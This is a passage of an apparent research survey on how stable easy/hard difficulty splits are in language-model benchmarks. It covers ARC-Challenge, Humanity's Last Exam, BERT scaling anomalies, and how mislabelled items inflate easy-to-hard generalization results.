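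One chance failure is therefore enough to raise an item's difficulty label. If each of four models independently has a 95% chance of getting an item right, the item gets the lowest label 81% of the time. It gets each of the other three labels 4% to 5% of the time, and in the remaining 5% of cases the largest model fails, so the item looks too hard for all four. With ten such models, the item gets the lowest label 60% of the time.

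Lucky guesses can also lower an item's difficulty label. Burns and colleagues turned every language task into a choice between two answers, so a model that can't solve an item may still guess the right answer. Suppose only model 4 can solve an item and the three smaller models guess independently. The item gets the correct label half the time, model 3's label a quarter of the time, and one of the two lowest labels the remaining quarter.

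Adding a model to the ladder can also change the label in either direction, even though the item and the four original models stay the same. In the original example, a new model between 2 and 3 lowers the item's difficulty to its own size if it succeeds. A new model between 3 and 4 raises the difficulty to model 4's size if it fails. If a new model larger than all the others fails, the item no longer has a smallest successful model.

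Burns and colleagues used these difficulty labels to test how much a model learns from easy training data. For each difficulty cutoff, they kept the training items at or below it and cut every set to the same size. They then trained a model on the correct labels and measured its accuracy on the full test set. Raising the cutoff generally raised accuracy, though large models often did well even when trained only on easy items. The accuracy of smaller models rose at first and then fell, generally once the cutoff passed what a model of that size could solve.

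The design keeps the number of training items constant, so the extra accuracy doesn't come from extra data. It also keeps label quality constant, but only if the datasets' labels are correct. The highest cutoff includes every item, even any that the largest model misses because the dataset's answer is wrong, and these items may have contributed to the drop in the smaller models. The test set also contained items of every difficulty, so the results don't show how accuracy changed on the hard items alone.

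### Items on which larger models do worse

The smallest-model rule assumes that once a model solves an item, larger models will solve it too. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* using five sizes of BERT, from BERT-Mini to BERT-Large. They pretrained each size ten times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 50 models per size for each task.

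Comparing just one model of each size is misleading. On MNLI, which tests whether one text implies another, one BERT-Large model did worse than one BERT-Base model on 4.5% of items and better on 7%. But two BERT-Base models fine-tuned with different seeds disagreed on 8% of items, about 4% in each direction, while their accuracies differed by only 0.1 points. Seed noise alone could have produced most of BERT-Large's apparent losses.

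To measure that noise, the team put five small and five large models in one group and the other five of each size in a second group. The two groups differ only in their seeds, so any gap between them on an item is due to chance. From BERT-Mini to BERT-Large, 4.22% of items had a drop of at least 40 percentage points, compared with 0.35% between the mixed groups.

The difference, 3.87%, is a lower bound on the share of items on which the larger model is really worse. If the larger model is at least as good on an item, the mixed groups show a false drop at least as often as the real comparison does, so the subtraction removes at least as many drops as are false. The team tried other sizes of drop and kept the one that gave the highest bound. For this calculation they combined the five fine-tuning runs of each pretrained copy into one model, because runs that share pretraining aren't independent.

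Over the three tasks, BERT-Large was worse than BERT-Mini on at least 1% to 4% of items, although its overall accuracy was 2 to 10 points higher. It was also worse than BERT-Base, which is closer to it in size, on at least 1.2% of MNLI items. Such items make up a larger share of a hard set than of the whole dataset. BERT-Large got about 16% of MNLI items wrong in an average run. If it misses between 40% and all of the items with a 40-point drop, they make up roughly a tenth to a quarter of its errors.

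Zhong and colleagues split the average error at each model size into a part that repeats across seeds and a part that comes from seed noise. Applying the earlier formula for two draws to these figures gives the Jaccard agreement between the hard sets of two models of the same size with different pretraining and fine-tuning seeds.

| BERT size | Average error on MNLI | Jaccard agreement of hard sets |
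|---|---|---|
| Mini | 25.6% | 0.66 |
| Small | 23.2% | 0.63 |
| Medium | 21.1% | 0.59 |
| Base | 18.7% | 0.56 |
| Large | 16.1% | 0.53 |

Agreement between seeds on the hard set falls as the models grow because errors become rarer, while the share of items on which seeds disagree stays at 10% to 11%. A researcher who uses a larger reference model to get a better split would therefore need more training runs to keep the hard set as stable. This applies to BERT classifiers on one task and may not hold for models that write out their answers.

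Wrong labels caused some of the real losses. Zhong and colleagues checked items that BERT-Mini almost always got right and BERT-Large almost always got wrong, mixed with ordinary items so that the checker didn't know which was which. On MNLI, 9% of the items BERT-Large almost always got wrong had a wrong label, compared with 5% of ordinary items. The figures were 10% and 1% on QQP, the question-pair task, and 10% and 0% on SST-2, the film-review task. Many more labels were debatable. But more than half of the labels in each task were clearly correct, and the losses still exceeded the chance level after the team allowed for the wrong labels. The team could not find a pattern in the correctly labelled items.

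Among items on which BERT-Medium had similar accuracy, those where accuracy had improved from Mini to Medium tended to show further improvement from Medium to Large. The correlations were all positive but weak, from 0.03 to 0.33. The order of difficulty therefore shifts to some extent in a consistent direction as models grow, so a split made with a small model should fit a slightly larger model better than a much larger one.

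### The same question with newer models

BERT is small by current standards, and later studies have examined whether the finding extends to models that generate text. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, gave 1,485 questions from five datasets to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. On 115 of the questions (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters outscored those with 70 billion or more by an average of 28.4 points.

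This share is higher than the bounds for BERT, but the comparison has no equivalent of the mixed groups. Each model answered once with greedy decoding, and some questions will favour the small models by luck. Suppose every model, small or large, has a 70% chance of solving a question, and there are only four large models. There is a 35% chance that at most two of the four solve it, which would look like a deficit of 20 points or more for the large models. The 28.4-point gap is also an overestimate, because Hakim measured it on questions he had selected for having a gap.

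His follow-up experiment is more informative. He suspected that the large models talked themselves out of correct answers, so he asked seven models to answer the 115 questions briefly, in under 50 words for mathematics and ten for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, and the small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. Regression to the mean would raise the large models' scores on questions they had failed, but it would also lower the small models' scores on questions they had passed, and those hardly moved. Answer length therefore probably explains part of the change. (Two of the four models in the large group had 32 and 67 billion parameters, less than the study's own minimum.)

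The effect of brevity depended on the dataset. Large models overtook small ones on the selected questions from GSM8K and from the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU. On BoolQ, a yes/no reading task, the gap barely changed, going from 23.5 points to 24.3. Some of the selected questions are therefore hard for large models only when the prompt lets them write at length, and a split made with a prompt that asks for brief answers would class them as easy.

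*On the Limits of Scale* (October 2026) reports a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. The larger model of a pair was ahead in 74.8% of comparisons on groups of related questions. When both models reasoned in writing before answering, the larger one solved 43.5% of the questions that only the smaller one had answered correctly under direct prompting, though it would have solved some of these on any second attempt. Of 375 cases in which the smaller model had led, the larger model moved ahead in 101 and the smaller kept a clear lead in 96, so written reasoning removed many of the larger models' losses but not all.

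### ARC-Challenge: two simple programs as the reference

The next two hard sets each come from a single round of filtering. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) collected 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school tests and sorted them with two simple programs. One searched a large collection of web text for a sentence that resembled the question together with one of its options. The other chose the option whose words occurred unusually often near the question's words. The Challenge Set contains the 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong, and the Easy Set contains the other 5,197.

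One Challenge question asks which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster. The search program found no sentence that stated this, and the second program answered wrongly because "mineral" often appears near "hardness", one of the wrong options. A student might find the question easy. The spread of school grades was nearly the same in the Easy and Challenge sets, with eighth-grade questions making up 41% of each.

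The team then tested several systems on the 1,172 Challenge questions and 2,376 Easy questions reserved for testing.

| System | Challenge score | Easy score |
|---|---|---|
| Search program, original text collection | 1.0% | 74.5% |
| Same search program, new text collection | 20.3% | 62.6% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| TableILP, which reasons over tables of facts | 27.0% | 36.2% |
| DGEM, a neural network | 27.1% | 59.0% |

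The original search program scored above zero only because it received partial credit for ties. DGEM had the highest Challenge score, but no system did significantly better than guessing.

Giving the search program different text to search raised its Challenge score from 1.0% to 20.3%. Most of that rise is the end of a selection effect, because the Challenge Set by definition contains only questions the original version failed. The new score also gives an estimate of how the split would have changed. About 237 of the 1,172 Challenge test questions would have left the set, since the search program now solves them. About 527 Easy questions were in the Easy Set only because the original search program solved them, and any that the new version missed would have moved to the Challenge Set. If it missed these as often as other Easy questions, about 197 would have moved, and the Jaccard agreement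 between the two Challenge Sets would be 0.68. The agreement could range from 0.55, if the new version missed all 527, to 0.80, if it missed none. Both programs always give the same answer to the same question, so none of the change comes from sampling.

ARC-Challenge is still in use. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses it to compare open models, with and without written reasoning and in Italian translation. Few of the strongest current models have recent published scores on it, but much weaker ones score near the maximum. In the 2025 experiment on reworded ARC questions described earlier, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 89% on Challenge questions in their original wording and 90% on Easy ones. The gap between the two sets was 32 points for the best system of 2018.

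### Humanity's Last Exam: frontier models as the reference

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea with several of the leading models of the time. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions in more than a hundred subjects, and the models tried each one before submission. A short-answer question passed only if the models could not solve it, and a multiple-choice question passed if they did worse on average than random guessing. Over 70,000 logged attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and two rounds of expert review reduced these to a public set of 2,500.

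A question could pass the filter by luck. Suppose five models each have an independent 30% chance of solving a question. There is a 17% chance that all five fail, which would make the question look impossible for them. If the writer makes three versions of equal difficulty, the chance that at least one gets past all five models is 42%. Writers had reason to try again, because the organisers offered prizes of $500 to $5,000 for the best questions. The organisers also encouraged writers to change a question, for example by adding answer options, when a model had reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

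Some models scored above zero on the finished set even though the filter was meant to remove questions they could answer. Phan and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent guessing. They kept the questions these models got right and warned that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress." Filtering again until no model answered any question correctly would have lowered the scores further, but it would also have selected more questions that the models failed by chance.

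GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the full benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. The highest score in the paper is 13.4%, for o3-mini on the questions without images. This kind of filter puts the models used in it at a disadvantage. If two models each solve 20% of all submissions, but not the same ones, and only the first is used in the filter, the first will score close to zero on the remaining questions, while the second may score almost 20%. A new model can therefore look much better than earlier ones without being any better. This effect can't explain differences among later models, because none of them were used in the filter.

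In September 2026, the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. The highest reported score on it is 80.2%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. This score isn't directly comparable with the 13.4%, because the questions differ, but it means that the newer model solves at least 800 of the benchmark's 2,500 questions, while o1 solved about 200. The Jaccard agreement between their hard sets is therefore at most 0.74. It would be that high only if the newer model solved everything that o1 solved and failed every question outside the subset.

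Errors in the answer keys are another source of instability. In July 2025, Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong. The exam's organisers partly confirmed this and have since started a regularly updated version.

Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys, because a model that gives the true answer to such a question is marked wrong. Suppose 2% of 70,000 submitted questions had a wrong key and all 1,400 of them passed the filter. They would make up 11% of the 13,000 questions that went on to review, more than five times their share of the submissions. Experts would then catch some of them.

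### Three ways a hard set dissolves

A rising score on a hard set can mean that all the items have become easier while keeping their order of difficulty. The Rasch model describes this case. Under it, a language model with ability 0 solves an easy item (difficulty β = −1) 73% of the time and a hard item (β = 1) 27% of the time, a gap of 46 points. A language model with ability 4 solves them 99% and 95% of the time, a gap of 4 points. The difference in difficulty is the same, but a test of ordinary length would barely detect it. Because the order hasn't changed, a researcher can restore the split by choosing a weaker reference model or sampling more answers.

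ARC doesn't fit this description well. In 2018, DGEM scored 59.0% on the Easy Set and 27.1% on the Challenge Set. Treating each set as a single item puts them 1.35 units apart on the Rasch scale, so a model that scores 90% on the Easy Set should score about 70% on the Challenge Set. But the 7-billion-parameter model scored 89%. Correcting for guessing would make the mismatch larger, because guessing accounts for nearly all of DGEM's Challenge score. The calculation is rough, since each set contains items of many difficulties and the newer model may have seen some of the questions in training.

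A better explanation for ARC is that the items' order of difficulty changed. Clark and colleagues point out that nearly all their systems began by searching for relevant sentences, so they shared the weakness that had defined the Challenge Set. TableILP was an exception, and its gap between the two sets was only 9 points, although it was also weak overall. The Challenge Set was hard mainly for programs that looked up answers, and models that work differently score about as well on it as on the rest. When the order changes in this way, neither more samples nor a weaker model of the new kind helps. The researcher has to decide which kind of solver the items should be hard for.

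Items with wrong answer keys don't get easier as models improve. Suppose a hard set has 1,000 items and 50 of them have a wrong key, which a capable model never matches. When the model fails everything, wrong keys account for 5% of its failures. When it scores 50%, they account for 10%, and at 90% they account for half, so half of a new hard set built from those remaining failures would be dataset errors. Wrong keys can also make it look as if the order of difficulty has changed, as the checks on BERT showed, because a weak model sometimes makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

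Wrong answer keys can't explain most of the early failures on Humanity's Last Exam. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the questions, so if 30% of those keys are wrong and all the others are right, the errors affect about 5% of the benchmark, while o3-mini missed 87% of the questions without images. The 30% estimate for chemistry and biology may not apply to mathematics, which supplies 41% of the questions, but even if 30% of all the keys were wrong, a perfect model would score about 70%, far above o3-mini. Wrong keys could matter much more for the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 misses only about 20% of HLE-Diamond, so if 5% of the keys in that set were wrong, they would account for a quarter of its failures, although the refinement may have removed many of the wrong keys.

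The overall scores can't show how much of the improvement since early 2025 came from questions getting easier while keeping the same order of difficulty, and how much came from changes in that order. Measuring this would take several answers per question from both old and new models. If the questions that new models solve least often are also the ones that old models solved least often, the order has not changed. If several strong models repeatedly give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, an expert should check the key before anyone counts the question as hard.

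## What an unstable split does to easy-to-hard results

Most easy-to-hard experiments label each item easy or hard once and then treat those labels as correct. If some labels are wrong, the measured accuracy gap between the two sets is usually too small, and easy training data usually looks like a better substitute for hard training data than it is.

### Wrong labels shrink the accuracy gap

Suppose every item has a true side, the one it would land on if the reference model answered it an unlimited number of times. Let ε be the share of the easy set that is really hard, and δ the share of the hard set that is really easy. If a model's accuracy is A on truly easy items and B on truly hard ones, its scores are

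easy set: (1 − ε)A + εB

hard set: (1 − δ)B + δA

and the difference between them is

measured gap = (1 − ε − δ)(A − B).

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on easy questions and 40% on hard ones. If a fifth of the questions in each set belong in the other, the model scores 72% on the easy set and 48% on the hard set, so the measured gap is 24 points instead of 40. If the labels are coin flips, the mislabelled fractions ε and δ add up to 1 and the gap disappears.

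The formula assumes that the researcher scores the model on new answers, because reusing the answers from the sorting would widen the gap. It also assumes that the misplaced items are typical of the side they belong on. Chance errors tend to break this assumption, since they mostly affect items near the boundary. Suppose accuracy falls steadily from 90% on the easiest item to 30% on the hardest, so that the two halves of the dataset average 75% and 45%. Swapping a random fifth of each half cuts the gap from 30 points to 18, but swapping the fifth of each half nearest the boundary cuts it only to 27.6. The formula's estimate is therefore close to the worst case for chance errors.

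Repeated splits give a rough estimate of ε and δ. If each split divides the dataset in half and every item has the same chance of a wrong label, then 1 − ε − δ equals √(1 − 2c), where c is the share of items that change sides between two independent splits. For the image difficulty scores described earlier, 5% to 20% of the images changed sides, so the gap would shrink to between 95% and 77% of its true size. This method misses errors that recur in every split. For example, if a length limit always cuts off the answer to an easy item, every split puts that item in the hard set, so the error never shows up as a disagreement between splits.

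*Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) gives some evidence about δ. It took math problems for which six sampled answers were all wrong and retried them with deterministic decoding, which involves no random draws. A single deterministic answer per problem solved between 0% and 9% of them, and several deterministic variants together solved more. Not all of these problems had wrong labels. A problem with a 5% success probability is still hard under a threshold of 0.1, and six sampled answers to it will all be wrong 74% of the time.

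### Wrong labels raise the supervision gap recovered

Suppose a model scores 50% on hard test items before training, 60% after training on easy data and 70% after training on hard data. Easy data gains 10 points and hard data gains 20, so the supervision gap recovered is 50%. Now suppose 20% of each training set is swapped into the other and the effects mix linearly. The "easy" set is now a fifth hard and yields 62%, while the "hard" set is a fifth easy and yields 68%. The gains are 12 and 18 points, so the supervision gap recovered rises to 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show that this mixing biases the supervision gap recovered upward.

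If S is the true supervision gap recovered, the same reasoning gives

measured value = (S(1 − ε) + ε) / (1 − δ + δS).

| True value | 10% of each set swapped | 20% swapped | 30% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 25% | 43% |
| 50% | 58% | 67% | 76% |
| 80% | 84% | 88% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A completely random split always gives 100%, because the two training sets are interchangeable. A high value can therefore mean that easy data is a good substitute for hard data, or that the split barely separates the two. Misplaced examples inflate the value less near the top of the range. If a fifth of each training set is on the wrong side, a measured value of 70% corresponds to a true value of about 55%, but a measured 97% corresponds to about 95%.

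Linear mixing is the weakest assumption here. Two hard examples in a prompt of ten might provide almost none of the benefit of ten, or most of it, which would make the bias larger. Boundary items again make the bias smaller, because swapping them hardly changes either training set.

The calculation also assumes that all the test items are hard. Suppose instead that a fifth of them are actually easy, and that both kinds of training add 10 points on those. With correct training sets, the overall gains become 10 points from easy training and 18 from hard training, and the supervision gap recovered rises from 50% to 56%. With errors in the training sets as well, it reaches 71%.

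Wrong answer keys can have a similar effect, because they are more common in hard sets and training on them makes hard data look less useful. Hase and colleagues tested this by adding wrong answers to college and high-school science questions, at twice the rate in the hard data as in the easy data. Easy data became the better training data once 10% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

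### Seven measures of difficulty and one verdict

Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in seven ways: school grade, expert rating, type of thinking required, number of reasoning steps, question length, answer length, and a measure based on model loss. They gave their main model, Llama-2-70b, eight or ten examples in the prompt, or trained it on 160 examples, and tested it on hard questions from four datasets. They concluded that easy data recovered 70% to 100% of the supervision gap.

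The loss-based measure used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Falcon, Mistral, Persimmon and the first Llama). For two of the three training methods, the team fine-tuned each model on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 examples, recorded the probability it gave to the right answer each time, and averaged the results. For prompting, they used the models without training. Averaging over four models and several training sizes should make this measure steadier than one based on a single right or wrong answer, but the team did not repeat the measurement to check.

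For this measure and the two length measures, the cutoffs were the 30th and 70th percentiles, and the items in between belonged to neither set. Leaving out the middle prevents most switches between easy and hard. Suppose two rounds of measurement correlate at 0.70 and the scores are normally distributed. About 4% of the easy items from the first round would be hard in the second, and another 32% would fall in the middle. Splitting the dataset in half instead would cause 25% of all items to switch. The team set the other cutoffs by hand, and the one between high-school and college questions in MMLU had no middle group.

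The published intervals for prompting cover six combinations of dataset and measure.

| Dataset and measure | Hard test items | Supervision gap recovered (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 1,588 | 96% (86 to 106) |
| ARC, expert rating | 1,588 | 98% (62 to 134) |
| ARC, type of thinking | 1,588 | 100% (80 to 120) |
| MMLU, high school or college | 603 | 97% (38 to 156) |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 427 | 72% (−21 to 165) |
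| GSM8K, reasoning steps | 333 | 79% (19 to 139) |

Only the first row gives a precise estimate. For StrategyQA, a set of yes/no trivia questions, the data leave open both that easy examples could be useless and that they could be better than hard ones. The paper calls the results statistically significant, but the p-value for both MMLU and StrategyQA is 0.079, above the usual limit of 0.05. The MMLU interval excludes zero, which is hard to reconcile with that p-value. These intervals don't cover the loss-based measure, for which the paper gives a chart and describes the recovery as high.

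The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the split. Each experiment used five seeds, which changed the training examples, and the team resampled the test items, but every item kept the same easy or hard label.

The seven measures had fairly low correlations with one another, so they must have put many items on different sides. Agreement between their results shows that the finding doesn't depend on errors that push the result in different directions under different measures. But wrong easy/hard labels push the supervision gap recovered towards 100% under every measure, so seven poor measures of difficulty would agree just as seven good ones would if easy data were an excellent substitute for hard data.

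Two of the team's other results show that the splits were partly informative. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose under nearly every measure, which would not happen with random labels. The team also trained on much easier questions, which are unlikely to be confused with the hard ones. Training on high school questions recovered 97% of the gap on college science questions, compared with 74% for eighth-grade questions and 57% for third-grade questions. The decline could come from cleaner separation, the greater distance in difficulty, or the change of dataset, since the school questions came from ARC. But even 57% is well above zero, so wrong difficulty labels are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

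### Noisy ratings from GPT-4 and cleaner ones from chess

Burns and colleagues also warned that their own difficulty ratings could be noisy and that the noise could make generalization look better. They had GPT-4 compare pairs of questions and say which was easier, then converted its answers into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They trained models on the easiest 30% or 50% of the questions, with correct answers, and tested them on harder ones. Accuracy rose more steeply with model size than in their main experiments, where a smaller model supplied the training answers. Each question took part in a limited number of random comparisons, and GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder even though the extra context may make some of them easier for small models.

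They also tested better difficulty labels, using chess puzzles with Elo ratings based on people's attempts to solve them online. They trained models on puzzles below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300 and tested them on puzzles above 2,000. On the hard puzzles, the trained models did about as well as untrained ones or slightly worse, so the supervision gap recovered was around zero or below. We would expect this if noisy labels had inflated the other results, but it's only one comparison, and chess differs from language tasks in other ways. The gap between training and test puzzles was also large, at least 700 Elo points, and the ratings were for whole puzzles, while the models predicted only the first move.

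### Ten bins from thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Hase and colleagues in a November 2025 paper that appeared at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026. They used the ten Rasch difficulty bins described earlier, training seven models on one bin at a time and testing them on the other nine.

Training usually helped most on neighbouring bins. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and on distant bins the trained model sometimes did worse than before training. This happened whether the training bins were easier or harder than the test bins. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bins lowered accuracy on easy ones. The pattern varied between models on GSM8K, where the Qwen2.5 models generalized moderately well across bins but the Llama models did not.

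The bins were very stable when the team refitted the Rasch model with random samples of 25%, 50% and 75% of the language models. The order of difficulty correlated with the original at 0.998 or higher. Even at 0.998, about 14% of the items would change bins if the difficulties were normally distributed, but almost all of them would move to an adjacent bin. Sampling the language models therefore adds almost no noise to the comparison between the easiest and hardest bins.

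The team tested two Qwen3 models that weren't used in the fit to see whether the order holds for newer models, which random samples from one leaderboard can't show. Their accuracy fell from the easy bins to the hard ones, which supports the order of the bins. Individual items could still be in the wrong bin for Qwen3, since a bin's average accuracy can stay low even if some of its items have become easy.

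The choice of statistical model matters more than the sample of language models. Kordi and colleagues also tried a version of the formula that gives each question its own maximum success rate. With the same data, this version placed questions that no model had solved in the middle difficulty bins, because a low maximum explains the failures as well as high difficulty does. They chose the Rasch model partly to avoid this.

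### Why the two verdicts differ

The two studies differ in much more than their measure of difficulty.

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Six human measures and one loss-based measure | Rasch difficulty from leaderboard answers |
| Groups | Two or three | Ten |
| Main models | Llama-2-70b, without instruction tuning | Seven instruction-tuned models, 1 to 14 billion parameters |
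| Training | 8 to 10 examples in the prompt, or 160 for fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning on one bin, about 76 to 1,203 examples |
| Result reported | Share of the gain from hard data | Change from the untrained model |
| Datasets | Four | Six, including ARC and GSM8K |

Kordi and colleagues give three likely reasons: their difficulty scores come from models, their bins are narrower, and they cover more kinds of task. Human and model difficulty disagree widely, with most correlations between the Rasch difficulties and the human measures below 0.3. In one of their examples, a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball pushed in the direction it is already moving (it speeds up) falls in the hardest of the ten bins.

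If human and model difficulty correlate at 0.3 and each splits the dataset in half, about 40% of each human-defined set is on the wrong side by the models' standard. A supervision gap recovered of 50% across model difficulty would then, by its formula, appear as 88% in the experiment with human labels. Both studies could therefore be right about their own kind of difficulty. If the question is whether people can supervise tasks that are hard for people, the human labels are not errors, and Hase and colleagues' figure is more relevant.

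Their loss-based split complicates this explanation, because it measured difficulty for models and still gave a high recovery. The narrower bins may matter more. Hase and colleagues also found weaker generalization across large gaps in difficulty, and the gap between the easiest and hardest tenths is larger than the gap between the lowest and highest 30%.

Much of the disagreement could also come from how the studies report their results. Calculating the supervision gap recovered requires knowing how much hard training data helps on hard test items. Kordi and colleagues could not measure this within a bin, because they used the whole bin for training. On ARC, training on any bin, easy or hard, produced almost no improvement on any other. Dividing one of these near-zero gains by another would not measure easy-to-hard generalization. Hase and colleagues' model had more to gain, since ten ordinary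 examples in the prompt raised its accuracy on ARC from 85.9% to 91.8%.

Individual results from the ten bins are also imprecise. An ARC bin has 117 items, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the team used the same random seed throughout instead of repeating the training. The overall pattern is more reliable because it recurs across several datasets and models. Wrong answer keys do not seem to cause the pattern. The team reviewed the hardest bin of GSM8K and found five wrong keys, fewer than 4% of its items.

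Nobody seems to have changed these conditions one at a time. An experiment could train Llama-2-70b on the Rasch bins with Hase and colleagues' method, holding back part of each bin for testing. This would show whether changing only the measure of difficulty reverses the conclusion.

### Training on the hardest tenth

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, compared easy and hard training data for reinforcement learning with GRPO. They measured difficulty by sampling five answers per problem in GSM8K and ten in Shuffled Objects, where the task is to track objects as people swap them. They then trained on the hardest 10% of the problems, the easiest 10%, the middle 10% or a random 10%.

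Five answers per problem allow only six possible pass rates, and a model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing all five attempts. The hardest tenth therefore includes many problems that another round of sampling would replace. But these random errors make the easy and hard training sets more alike, so they can't explain a large difference in results. On GSM8K, training on hard problems raised accuracy by 34 to 39 points for the three main models, compared with 3 to 15 points for training on easy ones.

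The difference probably has more to do with GRPO than with generalization. GRPO learns only from groups of answers with mixed results, and for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K these made up 3.7% of training steps on easy problems and 34.1% on hard ones. Llama-3.1-8B started out weaker and so had more mixed results on easy problems. When Pikus and colleagues trained it, it gained 36.5 points from easy problems and 40.3 from hard ones. For the three main models on GSM8K, training on random problems also produced gains only 1 to 5 points smaller than training on hard ones.

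A length limit or a mismatch in answer format may also have made some of Pikus and colleagues' problems look hard. Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points on GSM8K, so it can't have scored above 60.6% before training. The older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored about 90% on such problems in Ali's experiment, but only when it had enough room to answer. Training may therefore have partly taught the models to give answers that the scoring program could read.

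The paper also claims, based on 15 questions from AIME 2025, that training on hard problems carries over to much harder ones. The team counted a question as solved if at least one of eight answers was correct. Qwen3-4B solved five questions (33.3%) before training, six (40.0%) after training on hard problems, and four after training on medium problems. The team tested only this model and reported no repeated runs or intervals.

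A difference of one question could easily be due to chance. If the model has a 10% chance of answering correctly on each attempt at three of the questions, it has a 57% chance of solving each one within eight attempts, and two evaluations of the same model will give different totals about two-thirds of the time. Deshmukh and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from differences below about 6 points on a test of 40 problems. The difference here is 6.7 points, but scores on a test of only 15 problems are noisier, so it can't support a claim about generalization in either direction.

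### Repeating the experiment with new splits

No published study seems to have repeated an easy-to-hard experiment over many newly drawn splits. Chakma and colleagues came closest by comparing training under two rules for defining the hard set and recalculating gradient similarity for simulated hard sets. Hase and colleagues drew new training examples from a fixed split, and Kordi and colleagues refitted their difficulty estimates but reported no new training on the resulting bins.

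Such a study would sort the items again with new answers from the reference model, repeat the easy and hard training, and recalculate the supervision gap recovered each time. The spread of the results would show how much uncertainty the published intervals leave out. The average result would still be biased, because each new split would have about as many wrong labels as the old one.

Deliberately adding more wrong labels would help estimate the bias. In the example with 20% of each set swapped, the measured value was 67%, and raising the share to 30% would give 76%. Researchers who measured several such points could extend the curve back to zero errors if they had a separate estimate of the original error rate. The added errors should fall mostly on boundary items, as the original ones do.

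Computing time is an obstacle to testing many splits with some training methods, but not all. A typical prompting experiment with Llama-2-70b took Hase and colleagues about ten hours on four graphics cards, so running one experiment with easy examples and one with hard examples for each of 20 new splits would take about 400 hours on the same machine. Their linear classifiers used saved internal representations of each question and took almost no time to train, so the team could test hundreds of splits with little extra computing time.

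## Whether membership should be a fixed label or a probability

Redrawing a split many times makes sense only if an item's place in it is uncertain. Most published splits give each item one fixed label, for good reasons.

### The case for a fixed label

A published list of hard items lets anyone repeat a test exactly. ARC's Challenge Set has had the same 2,590 questions since 2018, so researchers can compare old and new models on identical questions. Hard sets defined separately for each model, like those for Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, don't allow this comparison.

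A fixed label can also record a fact about past results. For example, "GPT-4o-mini failed this question in all eight attempts" remains true whatever later samples show, and it requires no statistical model or theory of difficulty. The label also stays usable after a company withdraws the reference model and nobody can collect more answers from it.

Results on a fixed list are also more precise, if the aim is to measure accuracy on that list alone. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model answers each of 400 items once, with a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of them and a 10% chance on the other half. Its score has a standard error of 1.5 points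 as a measure of accuracy on those 400 items, but 2.5 points as a measure of accuracy on the population they came from.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) draws the same distinction between prediction noise, which comes from new answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. In the example, prediction noise contributes a variance of 0.09 per item and data noise contributes 0.16. Someone who only wants to rank models on this list of questions can ignore the data noise.

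A list fixed in advance also prevents researchers from choosing the split that suits them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites an experiment by Baumann and colleagues on data annotated by language models. By deliberately choosing the model and prompt, a researcher could reverse the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

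A noisy split may be good enough. Chakma and colleagues retested easy, learnable and unlearnable problems, and the three groups still improved at clearly different rates, although some problems were probably in the wrong group.

### The case for a probability

Easy-to-hard experiments are usually about difficulty, and the reference model's answers in one run are only evidence of it. If the model usually solves an item but happened to miss it in that run, the label "hard" misstates the item's difficulty, even though it records the run correctly. Every experiment that reuses the list repeats this error, so ten replications on one list can agree with each other and still be wrong about hard questions in general.

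Readers also can't tell from a label which items are near the boundary. The counts behind the label do contain this information, and Bayes' rule extracts it. Suppose that before seeing any answers, a researcher considers every success probability between 0 and 1 equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. After k correct answers in N, the probability of each value of p is proportional to p^k(1 − p)^(N−k), which is the distribution Beta(k + 1, N − k + 1). The chance that the item is truly hard is the part of this distribution at or below the threshold. With τ = 0.1:

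- No success in 8 answers gives Beta(1, 9), and the chance is 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%.
- One success in 8 gives Beta(2, 8), and the chance is 1 − 0.9⁹ − 9 × 0.1 × 0.9⁸, or 23%.
- No success in 32 gives Beta(1, 33), and the chance is 1 − 0.9³³, or 97%.

An item with three successes in 32 attempts has a pass rate of 0.094 and is labeled "hard", but the chance that it is truly hard is only 42%. A list of labels would not distinguish it from an item with no successes in 32 attempts.

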